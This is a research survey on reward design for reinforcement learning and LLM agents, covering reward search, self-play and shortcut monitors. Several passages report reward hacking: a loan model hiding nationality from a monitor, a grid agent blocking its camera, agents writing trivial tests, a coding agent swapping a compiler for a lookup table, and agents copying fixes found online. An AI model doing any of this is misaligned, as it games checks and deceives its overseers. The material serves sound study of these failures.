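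The fall in graded truth is also uncertain. An earlier version of this hacker appeared to lower it by 0.051, but two repeats of the same recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and Roussel withdrew the claim. The fall in the table is 0.038, which is smaller than the 0.052 difference between two evaluations of the unchanged ancestor (0.297 and 0.245). Using the same secret words for both models removes some of this noise. Even so, the hacker did better than the ancestor on about 36% of the words and worse on 35%, so its lower average comes from losses that were larger than its gains.

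This experiment shows that the model can represent a policy with more tile credit and probably less graded truth. The model learned this policy by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show that training on the reward would produce it.

### Whether successive versions converge

Of the four main projects, only the Slay the Spire 2 series follows a designer through several complete revisions of the reward meant to improve the agent. The series arrived at a reward that worked, at least for single fights, and chance is unlikely to explain the rise in win rate. In the code-repair project, fixing one term of the reward did not remove the exploit. In MiniHedgemony, the original scoring worked better than either modification.

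These differences may depend on how often the agent could succeed before the designer added extra reward terms. The untrained card player won 1–2% of its fights and needed help to get started. The language model in the code-repair project could already solve most problems, and the war-game agents had trained against rule-based opponents. Extra terms help such agents less and can still do harm. The travel-planning experiment by Wu and colleagues fits this pattern, because its sparse reward came close to the best result after the models had learned by imitation.

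The best reward also depends on the learning algorithm. *Reward Shaping in Multi-Agent Tag* compared eight rewards for a simulated game of tag, using two algorithms and three random seeds for each combination. With PPO, an outcome reward produced the worst hider, which escaped in 7% of games. With SAC (soft actor-critic), which also rewards varied behaviour, the same reward produced the best hider of all, which escaped in 87%. The reward with every extra term produced neither the best hider nor the best seeker. A designer who keeps revising a reward for PPO may be making up for a weakness that another algorithm doesn't have.

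Small improvements are hard to judge from single training runs because luck can affect the results. The code-repair project trained five controllers with each reward. If the students had trained only one with the sparse reward and one with the cost-aware reward, they would have seen one of 25 possible pairs of results. The cost-aware controller does better in 15 of those pairs, ties in 6, and does worse in 4. The collapse under the shaped reward, however, would have been obvious from any single run.

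Choosing the best of many versions adds a further bias. Suppose a designer tries eight rewards that all produce a true win rate of 50% and tests each agent on 100 games. The highest measured win rate will average about 57%, so the designer will seem to have made progress even though the rewards are equally good. Testing the chosen agent on new games removes this bias, but only new training runs can show whether the reward works reliably.

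Results from small models may not hold for larger ones. Roussel's model failed to exploit a reward that a simple script could exploit, so a stronger learner might succeed. The code-repair students expect their exploit to persist with larger controllers, because the fault lies in the reward, but they didn't test this. A larger model might also learn from an outcome reward that was too sparse for a small one, and then the designer wouldn't need the extra terms.

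## Trial and error by human experts and by language models

The people who revised rewards for card games and word games mostly worked alone, so it is hard to tell how typical their mistakes were. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

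The test case was a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water, where a thirsty agent can't eat. The agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. An episode lasts 200 steps, and the true objective is to avoid hunger on as many of them as possible. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

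Booth and colleagues chose each number in a reward function from nine values, discarded combinations that clearly rewarded the wrong behaviour, and trained ten agents on each of the 5,196 reward functions that remained. They then ranked the reward functions by the agents' results on the true objective. Changing one setting of the learning algorithm produced an almost unrelated ranking. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, agreement was 0.07 when they lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when they made the agent learn more slowly from each experience. For 107 reward functions written by experts, agreement between pairs of learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

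They call the problem *reward overfitting*. A reward is overfit to one learning set-up if another reward does worse there but better across a wider range of set-ups. For example, one reward produced agents that were fed on 232,055 of a million training steps with one algorithm and on 107 steps with another. Luck probably widened that gap, but it was still large in 30 further runs with each algorithm, which averaged about 139,000 and 15,000 steps.

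The rankings may overstate how much a reward depends on the learner. Chance differences between training runs also push agreement towards zero, and ten agents per reward are too few to average them out reliably. Changing the discount also changes which policy a reward favours, so some of the disagreement reflects a different goal. But a reward can still depend on the learner, as the game of tag also suggested, so a designer who switches to a better algorithm may have to start revising the reward again.

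The best reward can change during a single training run. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, copied a partly trained agent, trained each copy briefly under a different candidate reward and compared the results. While the agent was weak, the ranking of the candidates was unreliable. On a simulated robot-arm task, agents trained throughout on the reward closest to the task ended with an average success score of 0.022. Agents that started with a denser reward and soon switched to the closest one reached 0.163, while those that spent twice as long on the denser reward before switching reached 0.089. These are averages of only eight runs that varied a lot, but they suggest that a designer who compares rewards early in training may discard the one that would work best later.

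### Thirty experts and a small grid

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to train the best agent they could in an hour. Each chose the four reward values, the algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the obvious reward of 1 for each step the agent spent fed and 0 otherwise, yet 97% of the experts added something to it.

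The researchers checked the submitted rewards by calculating the best policy under each one and measuring how long it kept the agent fed. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the rewards led to a policy that kept the agent fed for as long as possible. When they were in opposite corners, only 47% did. So more than half of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy fell short in at least one layout of a grid with 16 or 36 squares.

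Booth and colleagues trace most of these errors to experts scoring each situation by how good it looked, which happened in 83% of the sessions. One expert gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. These numbers are defensible as judgments of single moments, but the agent maximises their sum, so it can keep collecting 0.3 per step by standing next to the water while hungry.

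Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the longest distance in the smaller grid. An agent that has just drunk has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food before it is thirsty again. If it arrives in time, it can eat for about ten steps, earning about 1 per step, but it then has to walk back for nine steps, hungry and thirsty, losing 1 per step. The reward from eating barely exceeds the loss on the walk back, and on most trips the agent gets thirsty before it can eat. The best policy under this reward is therefore to drink forever. Only 30% of the experts remarked on how rewards accumulate.

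The study also reports that 15 of the 22 experts it could test (68%) had overfitted their reward. It counts experts as overfitting if a reward they had tried earlier outperformed their final choice by at least four fed steps per episode under any of three standard algorithms. This figure is weaker because the test left out the algorithm and settings each expert had actually used, so it can't distinguish a reward that fitted one learner too closely from one that was just a poor choice.

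Booth and colleagues suggest that designers define the reward twice, once to state the problem and once, as a setting of the algorithm, to help the agent learn. The first definition stays fixed, so designers can judge every revision of the second against it. This was easy in their own grid task, where they could count the steps the agent spent fed.

### Handing the loop to a language model

A program can revise the reward function if a fixed measure of fitness exists. Most later work starts from Eureka, a system that Ma and colleagues built around GPT-4. The language model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 reward functions. Eureka trains an agent on each one and measures the agent's fitness. The model then receives the best reward function and a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes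 16 new versions. Each search has five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 reward functions per task.

The record gives the model more information than a final score would. If a term hardly changes during training, for example, the agent isn't learning from it, and the model can rescale or replace it. When Ma and colleagues gave the model only fitness values instead of the record, the average score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

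Eureka's developers tested it on 29 simulated robot tasks, including handing objects from one robot hand to another. Their headline result is that its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of them, but their detailed account says its rewards were better than or on a par with the human ones on those 24. The training settings favoured the human rewards because they had been tuned to make those rewards work. Eureka had the advantage of choosing among hundreds of candidates using the same measure that later decided the comparison.

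Eureka did better still when it started from the human-written reward instead of from scratch, even where that reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suspect that people know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward. This is consistent with what the experts in the grid world knew, since all of them understood that the agent had to drink before it could eat.

### Six methods and thirty design choices

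Other groups soon published variations on Eureka, each with its own tasks, language model and training budget. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, from October 2026, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs such methods in one program, and compares six of them on 21 simulated robotics tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote the rewards for all six methods, and all but one method trained 40 agents per search, eight in each of five rounds.

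Five of the six methods can use the benchmark's own measure of success during the search. The sixth, *RDA* (2026), has no access to that measure. Instead, a model that can interpret images splits the instruction into subtasks and judges from video frames how well the agent carried out each one. *RF-Agent* (2026), one of the other five, arranges the rewards in a tree and selects which branch to extend, much as a chess program selects which line to examine.

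These differences mattered less than one might think. REvolve, which evolves rewards in several separate populations, did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and RDA did best on the fourth. No other method was consistently better than the rest. CARD, the exception to the common budget, trained only four agents per search. It did worse, but by less than might be expected from a tenfold cut in training.

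The BIRD researchers then took 30 design choices, some from published methods and some of their own, and switched each one on separately in up to three methods and nine tasks. Four clearly helped:

- testing the agent as it was when its return under its own reward peaked, instead of at the end of training
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- scoring candidates by whether the agent completed the task
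- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, about one would still look helpful by chance, so most of these four probably do help. None of them concerns what the reward should contain. Giving the model tips on reward engineering had no clear benefit, and neither did reporting each term of the reward separately, although a similar record had seemed important in Eureka. The language model and the tasks had both changed since then, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that a finding about reward design can transfer poorly.

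The researchers also tuned the search procedure by trying 24 variations on RDA on four tasks. The last variation beat RDA by 0.21 on a success scale from 0 to 1. Over all 21 tasks, this version and an otherwise identical one that ranked rewards by the benchmark's measure came first and second, even when the researchers excluded the four tuning tasks.

### Why later rounds add little

Performance improved less with each round. The BIRD researchers say this is probably because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusts the weights.

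They also measured how far each round's best reward was from the *reference reward*, the benchmark's own reward, which the language model never sees. The distance is 0 for two rewards with the same best policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On ten robot-arm tasks, the rewards from three of the four methods they measured started at a distance of about 0.2 and stayed there. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in 1 of 40 combinations of method and task and rose significantly in 10. A reward's distance also barely predicted how well its agent would score.

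The steady distance is consistent with small adjustments but doesn't prove them, because a reward can change a lot while staying equally far from the benchmark's reward. It does show that the search wasn't gradually recovering the benchmark's reward. The search didn't need to recover it, since a good reward need not resemble the measure of fitness.

A further test compared revising rewards with simply writing more of them. With 16 candidates, results on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks were about the same whether the model wrote all 16 at once or revised them over several rounds. On three harder tasks, writing them all at once did worst. With 80 candidates, a single round without feedback did about as well as ten rounds of eight. Ma and colleagues had called Eureka's repeated revision indispensable because two rounds of 16 beat one round of 32. In BIRD, trying more first drafts could achieve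 much of what revision did.

### High scores and strange gaits

Two of the BIRD researchers watched 257 clips of trained agents and rated whether each agent had completed its task. For most clips, they also rated whether the agent had done so in the way they expected. Their completion ratings matched the benchmark scores well for robot arms opening drawers or pressing buttons, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.36 for robots caring for a patient and 0.26 for humanoid robots walking and crawling.

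The humanoid tasks come from the HumanoidBench benchmark. Its walking reward combines an upright posture, a forward speed of 1 metre per second and low effort, but has no term for stepping. Of the 67 trained policies in the sample, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many flailed their way forward. To check that the reward was at fault rather than the training, the researchers wrote two simple controllers by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a comparable reward.

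Whether such a policy has failed depends on what the designer wanted. If the designer wanted only speed, a policy that flails has succeeded, even if it looks ugly. Failure is clearer in the care tasks, where one agent scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

The study covered only nine policies on two tasks. That is enough to show that a policy can score highly without behaving as intended, but not to estimate how often this happens. Both raters knew the study's purpose, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion.

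Replacing the benchmark's score with ratings from a model that watches the video doesn't solve the problem. On the best policies, the model's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the gap for human raters. Some of that difference may be because the model's ratings were more accurate than the score, given what the benchmark rewarded. But contact force and exact speed are hard for both people and models to see on video, and if a judge can't tell a good policy from a very good one, the search can't use its ratings to improve a good policy further.

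### What a search needs from its score

Each of these systems revises the reward to improve a score that stands in for fitness. If that score has a loophole, a better search is more likely to find it. Automating the revision therefore shifts the difficulty of specifying the task from the person who writes the reward to whoever writes or judges the score.

This is still progress, because a score is easier to write than a reward. It only has to grade finished agents, so it can be as sparse as a win or a loss. People can also supply the score directly. When Ma and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run, a person described in words what was wrong with its gait, and Eureka revised the reward accordingly. Most of 20 outside viewers preferred the resulting agent to the one from the original search, although the new agent ran a little slower.

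Faulty feedback, however, can lead a language model to make its rewards worse. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a model automatic warnings about its rewards, including one that flagged possible reward hacking when an agent earned a lot of reward but seldom succeeded. The simulator did not define success for a task in which a one-legged robot hops forward, so the success rate was always zero and the warning appeared in every round. The model responded by removing reward terms that had been working. Agents trained on its rewards scored 525, compared with 882 for agents that spent the same total training time on the simulator's ordinary reward.

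The grid worlds in the same study come closer to long-range planning than BIRD does, because the agent must complete several steps in order. The table shows average success rates over ten training runs.

| Task | Success reward only | Model's first attempt | After up to three revisions | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
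| Find the way through a corridor with a locked door | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Move a ball, then use a key and a door to reach a box | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Cross six rooms | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Revision appears to work very well on the first two tasks, but this may be partly because the revising model had also received a list of common mistakes, such as rewarding every step forward, which had taught one agent to walk in circles. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the list and a full description of the task for its first attempt as well, revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points in six comparisons, and none of the differences was statistically reliable.

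On the last two tasks, no reward worked. The agents had only 3,000 episodes to learn in, so longer training might have helped. But if every candidate reward produces an agent that scores zero, the search has no basis for choosing which reward to keep. GRPO has the same problem when every attempt in a group fails. Suppose one reward in a hundred leads to an agent that ever succeeds. A search over 40 candidates then has a 33% chance of including such a reward, and one over 400 has a 98% chance. Each candidate requires a full training run, and *RF-Agent* concedes that its method doesn't reduce this computation. At the one or two hours that the Slay the Spire 2 developer spent on each version, testing 400 candidates on single fights would take two to five weeks of computing.

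A designer could let the search use a denser score, such as points partway through a game. But partial credit then causes the same problem in the search for a reward that it causes in the reward itself. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) reports that across eight strategy games, the position with the higher score led to the worse outcome in 8–68% of the pairs compared.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* nevertheless argues for more search. It cites Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with enough computing power tend to overtake methods built on human intuition. Rewards that language models found by search have already beaten many written by hand. In BIRD, a modest search over procedures helped more than most of the researchers' own ideas.

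This argument is strongest where the score is hard to fake. A chess program's results against many strong opponents measure what its designer wants much better than forward speed measures walking. A wide search could therefore reasonably take over writing the intermediate rewards, provided some candidates win some games and the designer can pay for the training. For a negotiation or a public policy, people disagree about the final score itself, and testing more candidates won't settle that disagreement. The BIRD researchers expect stronger language models to widen the gap between the score and the designer's intention unless the search also measures that intention.

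## Training signals that replace hand-written intermediate rewards

A person or a language model can search for a reward function, but the search still produces a written formula for intermediate progress. Designers can instead take the training signal from the outcomes of finished games, an overseer's forecasts, people's comparisons of two attempts, or a program that checks the result.

### Self-play on the outcome reward alone

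AlphaZero learned to play board games well without any intermediate reward. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it only the rules of each game and the final result z (1, 0 or −1). Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability p for each move and a value v, which is an estimate of z.

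Before each move, the program simulates many continuations. It favours moves that the network rates highly or that it has rarely tried, and it uses v to judge the positions it reaches, so it doesn't have to play every line to the end. After the game, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The squared difference pulls the value of each position towards the game's actual result. The logarithm pulls the network's move probabilities towards π, the moves the search preferred. The last term keeps the parameters small.

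AlphaZero learns a value function from complete games and uses it in place of hand-written intermediate rewards. If the positions after a certain sacrifice tend to lead to wins, their values rise, and the search can then choose the sacrifice even when the win is too many moves away for it to reach. Stockfish, a champion chess program of the time, instead evaluated positions by weighting features that experts had chosen, such as material, pawn structure and king safety.

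In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72. It beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 wins to 8, with two draws, and an earlier DeepMind program for Go by 60 wins to 40. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that no scientist had found successful rules of thumb for Go, so a designer would have had little to base an intermediate reward on.

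The search needs an exact simulator because it evaluates moves using simulated positions. Even small simulator errors quickly matter, as in the earlier example of planning with a faulty model. Self-play also needs a clear result and a great many games. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions, and used 5,000 specialised chips just to play the games. It overtook Stockfish after four hours, but few projects could afford that much hardware.

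For games like chess, self-play removes the need for hand-written partial credit. A negotiator, however, has no exact model of the other side, cannot hold millions of practice talks, and often has no agreed winner to learn from. Using self-play there would first require building a simulator and defining the result, both of which are difficult.

### Learning what a position is worth from replays

In Freeciv, an open-source strategy game, players found cities, research technologies, and fight or negotiate with their neighbours. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to play for 120 turns against three built-in computer players. The training objective was the model's score at the end of the game, which depends on things such as its citizens, technologies and wonders.

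Giving partial credit for Freeciv's current score can be misleading, because a player who invests in growth may fall behind on the scoreboard and still finish ahead. A *scoreboard trap* is a pair of positions in which the one with the higher current score leads to the worse final result. Traps made up 55% of pairs in the first tenth of the game and 8% in the last. Simple scores mislead in other games too. Choosing between positions by the number of discs was wrong for 68% of pairs in Othello, and choosing by the value of the pieces was wrong for 16% of pairs in chess.

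To estimate what a position was worth, the researchers saved it, let the built-in players finish the game eight times and averaged the final scores. They also used results from the agent's own games. They then trained another language model, the *judge*, on 10,800 pairs of positions to predict which position in each pair would end with the higher score.

The judge chose correctly on 77.5% of traps from new games. Ready-made language models, including GPT-6 Astra, scored 26–34%, worse than guessing, apparently because they relied on the current score. The judge's training labels had to come from real outcomes. In a smaller test, a judge trained on replay results got 61% of traps right, while one trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's labels for the same pairs got 39%.

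The current score is right, by definition, on every pair that isn't a trap, and the judge was right on 87.8% of those. If t is the share of traps, the judge ranks more pairs correctly than the score when

$$0.775t + 0.878(1-t) > 1-t, \quad\text{so}\quad t > 0.136$$

This suggests that the judge should help in the middle of the game. Among training games that began from the same position, traps made up 18–22% of pairs between turns 30 and 69, but 10% or less from turn 70 onward. Traps are also common early in the game, but the judge can hardly distinguish good positions from bad ones at that stage.

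To turn comparisons into a reward, the program compares each new position with four reference positions whose final scores it knows. Suppose those scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the judge gives the new position chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 of doing better. The average chance is 0.5, so the potential Φ is the midpoint of the reference scores, 25. If R is the final score, the training signal for decision t is

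$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T-1}\lambda^{k-t}\big(\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big) + \lambda^{T-t}\big(R-\Phi(s_T)\big)$$

With λ = 1, the changes in potential would cancel and leave R − Φ(s_t), so only the final score would distinguish one action from another. The researchers used λ = 0.9, which gives the difference between the final score and the last potential a weight of only 1.5% if the game ends 40 decisions later. Training therefore depends heavily on the judge, and the usual guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't protect the agent from the judge's mistakes.

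### How the replay signal performed in Freeciv

The agents trained in four phases, with 20, 40, 80 and 120 turns remaining. Each phase used 768 games and started from the previous phase's agent. The researchers compared the end-of-game score, the current score and the judge as rewards. For the full game, they also tried two hybrid rewards, which began with one of the simpler signals and shifted to the judge around turn 35.

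The table shows how much each phase raised the average final score on 45 new starting positions. The figures in brackets are for the three training runs.

| Turns left | End-of-game score | Current score | Judge | Current score, then judge | End-of-game score, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 (1.1, 0.9, −0.4) | 2.72 (1.4, 3.3, 3.5) | 0.62 (1.9, −0.3, 0.3) | – | – |
| 40 | 7.11 (7.2, 7.0, 7.1) | 3.68 (7.0, 1.9, 2.2) | 3.61 (7.4, 3.9, −0.4) | – | – |
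| 80 | 5.04 (4.7, 3.0, 7.4) | 0.83 (−0.1, 1.4, 1.1) | 8.94 (5.4, 9.9, 11.6) | – | – |
| 120 | 2.87 (4.3, 4.6, −0.3) | 4.87 (5.8, 6.3, 2.5) | 2.77 (5.1, 2.6, 0.6) | 5.21 (6.2, 5.5, 3.9) | 5.15 (7.2, 5.2, 3.1) |

With 80 turns left, agents trained with the judge gained 77% more than agents trained on the end-of-game score. But the two groups started this phase at different levels. The agents trained on the end-of-game score had gained twice as much in the previous phase, so they may have had less left to learn.

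If the paper lists its runs in the same order throughout, the judge run that gained 11.6 points, more than any other run, still finished the phase with the lowest score of any single-reward run, 52.4. It had started at about 40.8, close to the untrained model's 40.7.

By the end of training, the differences in full games were small.

| Agent | Final score | Games in which it was eliminated |
|---|---|---|
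| Untrained model | 7.38 | 30.0% |
| Best agent that used prompts without training | 13.23 | 8.8% |
| Trained on end-of-game score | 23.21 | 4.2% |
| Trained on current score | 23.29 | 3.5% |
| Trained on judge | 21.30 | 9.7% |
| Trained on current score, then judge | 22.37 | 6.0% |
| Trained on end-of-game score, then judge | 23.35 | 4.0% |

The best hybrid beat the plain end-of-game score by 0.14 points. The two hybrids and the judge-only agents began the last phase from the same checkpoints, but subtracting their gains from their final scores gives starting scores between 17.2 and 18.5, so even a one-point difference may be noise.

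The shared checkpoints make the comparison among those agents fair, and both hybrids gained more than the judge alone in all three runs. The order of the training signals also mattered. Starting with the judge and ending with the end-of-game score gained only 1.76 points, while using the current score, then the judge, then the end-of-game score gained 2.84.

Across all the agent's games, the current score predicted the final score better than the judge did at every stage, which also complicates the explanation that the judge helps by ranking positions better. The score did better partly because some starting positions are luckier than others. Between turns 50 and 69, the higher score went with the worse result in only 4% of pairs with different starts, but in 22% of pairs with the same start. An agent has to learn which decisions were good from a given start, and the score is much less reliable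 for that.

With the replay signal, the designer doesn't have to define a good position, but still needs a game that a program can save and restart with little computation, and a final score worth maximising. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of coding agents, calls this kind of sampling impractical for long programming tasks, and finds that judges trained to predict results from unfinished attempts can become unreliable when the agent changes. The Freeciv replays may have a related problem. They mostly measured a position's value to the built-in players, so a clever plan that only the trained agent could carry out might look worthless.

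### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Learned values still give the agent credit for anything that leads to a good measured outcome, including a plan that tampers with the measurement. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive by training the agent on one step at a time. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the return, the agent maximises

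$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the *approval*, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a model of people's judgments or a hand-written rule. Later rewards count for nothing, as if the discount factor were zero.

The overseer's approval serves the same purpose as the optimal value function in ideal potential-based shaping, but MONA has no later rewards to correct errors in the overseer's forecast.

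Suppose the approval in the eight-word position is the overseer's estimate of the chance of winning. An overseer who understands the puzzle gives FILMS 0.625 and a candidate 0.25, so the agent learns to open with FILMS. An overseer who thinks a guess is worthless unless it could be the answer gives FILMS 0. The agent then never learns to play FILMS, however many games it would have won, because a win on the last guess adds nothing to the first guess's reward. An ordinary agent could learn to open with FILMS from the results of its games.

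Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent, unlike an ordinary agent, has no incentive to influence later situations or rewards through its choice of action. It still has an incentive to win approval for the current action, for example by misleading the overseer. MONA therefore targets *multi-step* hacks, which need at least two actions that would not work separately, but does not address *single-step* ones. The theorem covers only the incentives from training, so a model might still pursue a multi-step hack for other reasons.

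They tested three tasks designed to tempt the agent:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Its tests earned reward for being correct, but not for covering the problem.
- A language model summarised a loan application and then decided on it. Nationality helped predict the result, but a monitor looked for any mention of it in the model's notes.
- An agent in a small grid world was supposed to deliver one block, but could score twice by first blocking the camera that watched it.

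With ordinary training, the programming agent learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made the code trivial. The loan model learned to hide the nationality in its notes, and the grid agent learned to block the camera. MONA agents did none of these things. In ten training runs per method on the programming task, they earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on thorough hidden tests. A MONA agent gains nothing from writing easy tests, because the reward for passing them comes one step later, too late to count toward writing them.

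The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When it did, multi-step hacking could return even though the agent was still optimising one step at a time. The Freeciv judge would break this rule because some of its labels came from the outcomes of the agent's own games.

MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn a long-range strategy whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and only later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved the move, so MONA would not have trained an agent to play it.

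Giving up strategies that nobody understands, as MONA does, would be a pure loss in Go, where the outcome reward is exactly right. Where the reward may be wrong, such a strategy could be either brilliant or an exploit. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they considered the harm those systems could do too limited to justify its drawbacks. Both of their language-model tasks lasted only two steps, so the results are weak evidence of how much ability MONA would sacrifice in a long task.

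### Repairing a reward with people's comparisons

In MONA, an overseer judges actions in advance. People usually find it easier to compare two finished attempts, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use such comparisons to correct a designer's existing reward. In one of their examples, a traffic system is rewarded for average speed. The vehicles can raise the average by blocking motorway entry ramps, because cars that can't join don't slow anyone down.

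The method starts with the flawed proxy and a reference policy, such as an older system. It trains an agent on the proxy, runs both the agent and the reference policy, and asks people which of two complete episodes they prefer. From the answers it learns a correction g for each step, and then trains a new agent on

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The cycle then repeats. The correction must make the person's stated preference likely under a model in which the probability of preferring an episode is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is its return minus the other episode's return. Suppose the proxy gives a return of 12 to an episode in which cars block the ramp and 10 to one in which traffic flows. If a person prefers the second, the proxy gave that choice a probability of only 12%. If the correction subtracts 4 from the blocking episode's return, the probability rises to 88%.

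Adding 4 to the good episode would fit the answer equally well. The method is biased towards the subtraction because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high for some behaviour. It is also biased against changing the rewards of episodes that the proxy already ranked correctly. Both biases weaken over the rounds, so enough evidence can override them.

The guarantee covers a variant that explores more deliberately, in environments with a finite number of situations and actions. It limits the *regret*, the total return lost across all rounds compared with using the best policy throughout. The regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features of an episode. The designer must therefore know all the features that matter, though not their weights.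 For a long negotiation, listing those features may be the hardest part.

The bound also only matches, up to a constant factor, that of an earlier method that doesn't use a proxy. The evidence that a proxy helps comes from experiments on tasks known for reward hacking, where the method did at least as well as the alternatives and needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. However, a formula based on the true reward made the comparisons, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people overlook an exploit or misjudge a plan.

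Repair automates much of the loop that designers otherwise carry out by hand, but the people who compare episodes now face the difficulty of specifying the goal. It can't express more goals than an ordinary reward, because the correction also depends only on the current step. For example, it still couldn't express the two-gates goal.

### Passing the tests without building the program

People can't compare two 50,000-line programs as easily as two traffic videos, so developers rely on automated tests, which are also a convenient outcome reward. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading such tests can be. It gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a small file reader to the core of an operating system, with reference solutions of 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The agents could see tests of each feature separately, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would.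 The agents received no further training, but a search program repeatedly prompted them to improve their code and, in some versions, kept the code that passed the largest number of visible tests.

Every model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. For one agent, Claude Code, the pass rate was 43–48 percentage points lower on hidden tests than on visible ones. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size. Size predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000.

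In one case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. It ran the test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and looked them up. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search discarded that version because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

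That replacement is reward hacking in the strict sense, but most of the gaps between visible and hidden test results have a more ordinary cause. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because the agent had built each feature separately and the features didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but an agent that is really trying to solve a hard problem can also pass the simple tests and fail the ones that combine features. More capable models have smaller gaps, which is consistent with either explanation.

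Letting the agents also see tests that combined features helped in some cases. It shrank the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed it on several others. An agent can learn from extra tests what it has neglected and still lack the ability to build it.

### Rebuilding the checker as the agent improves

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, concludes that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". AlphaZero is a counterexample to the literal claim, because its reward never changed. The claim is more plausible for tests and other proxies, since a stronger agent can find flaws in them that a weaker one missed. The team responds by repeatedly rebuilding the checker during training.

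Their main example is an agent that fixes bugs in real software and earns reward when its fix passes the tests. Some agents searched the internet for the original fix and copied it. The team added a monitor that reads the record of each attempt and penalises such shortcuts. After each stretch of training, a language model reviews a sample of recent attempts for new tricks, and the team adds any that recur to the monitor's list.

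| Average over three sets of tasks | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The total pass rate fell while honest success rose, so a team that looked only at the tests would have chosen the worse agent. But the same monitor supplied the penalty and the measurement. An agent that had learned a shortcut missing from the list would count as honest, so 0.6% is a lower limit. The experiment compared a regularly updated monitor with none at all, so it doesn't show how much the updates improved on a fixed monitor.

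The team also replaced a checker for web pages. The original judged the code and screenshots, and the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. A new checker that clicked through each page in a browser gave better results on test problems, and the length of the code stayed stable.

The team used a language model to evaluate whole programs written from a description. The evaluator turns the description into a checklist, writes and runs its own tests, and gives an overall score. Early versions sometimes judged code without running it, or repaired the program before grading it. The first revised version picked the best of up to four programs in 57.9% of cases. Better instructions raised this to 67.4%, but still more detailed instructions lowered it to 59.6%.

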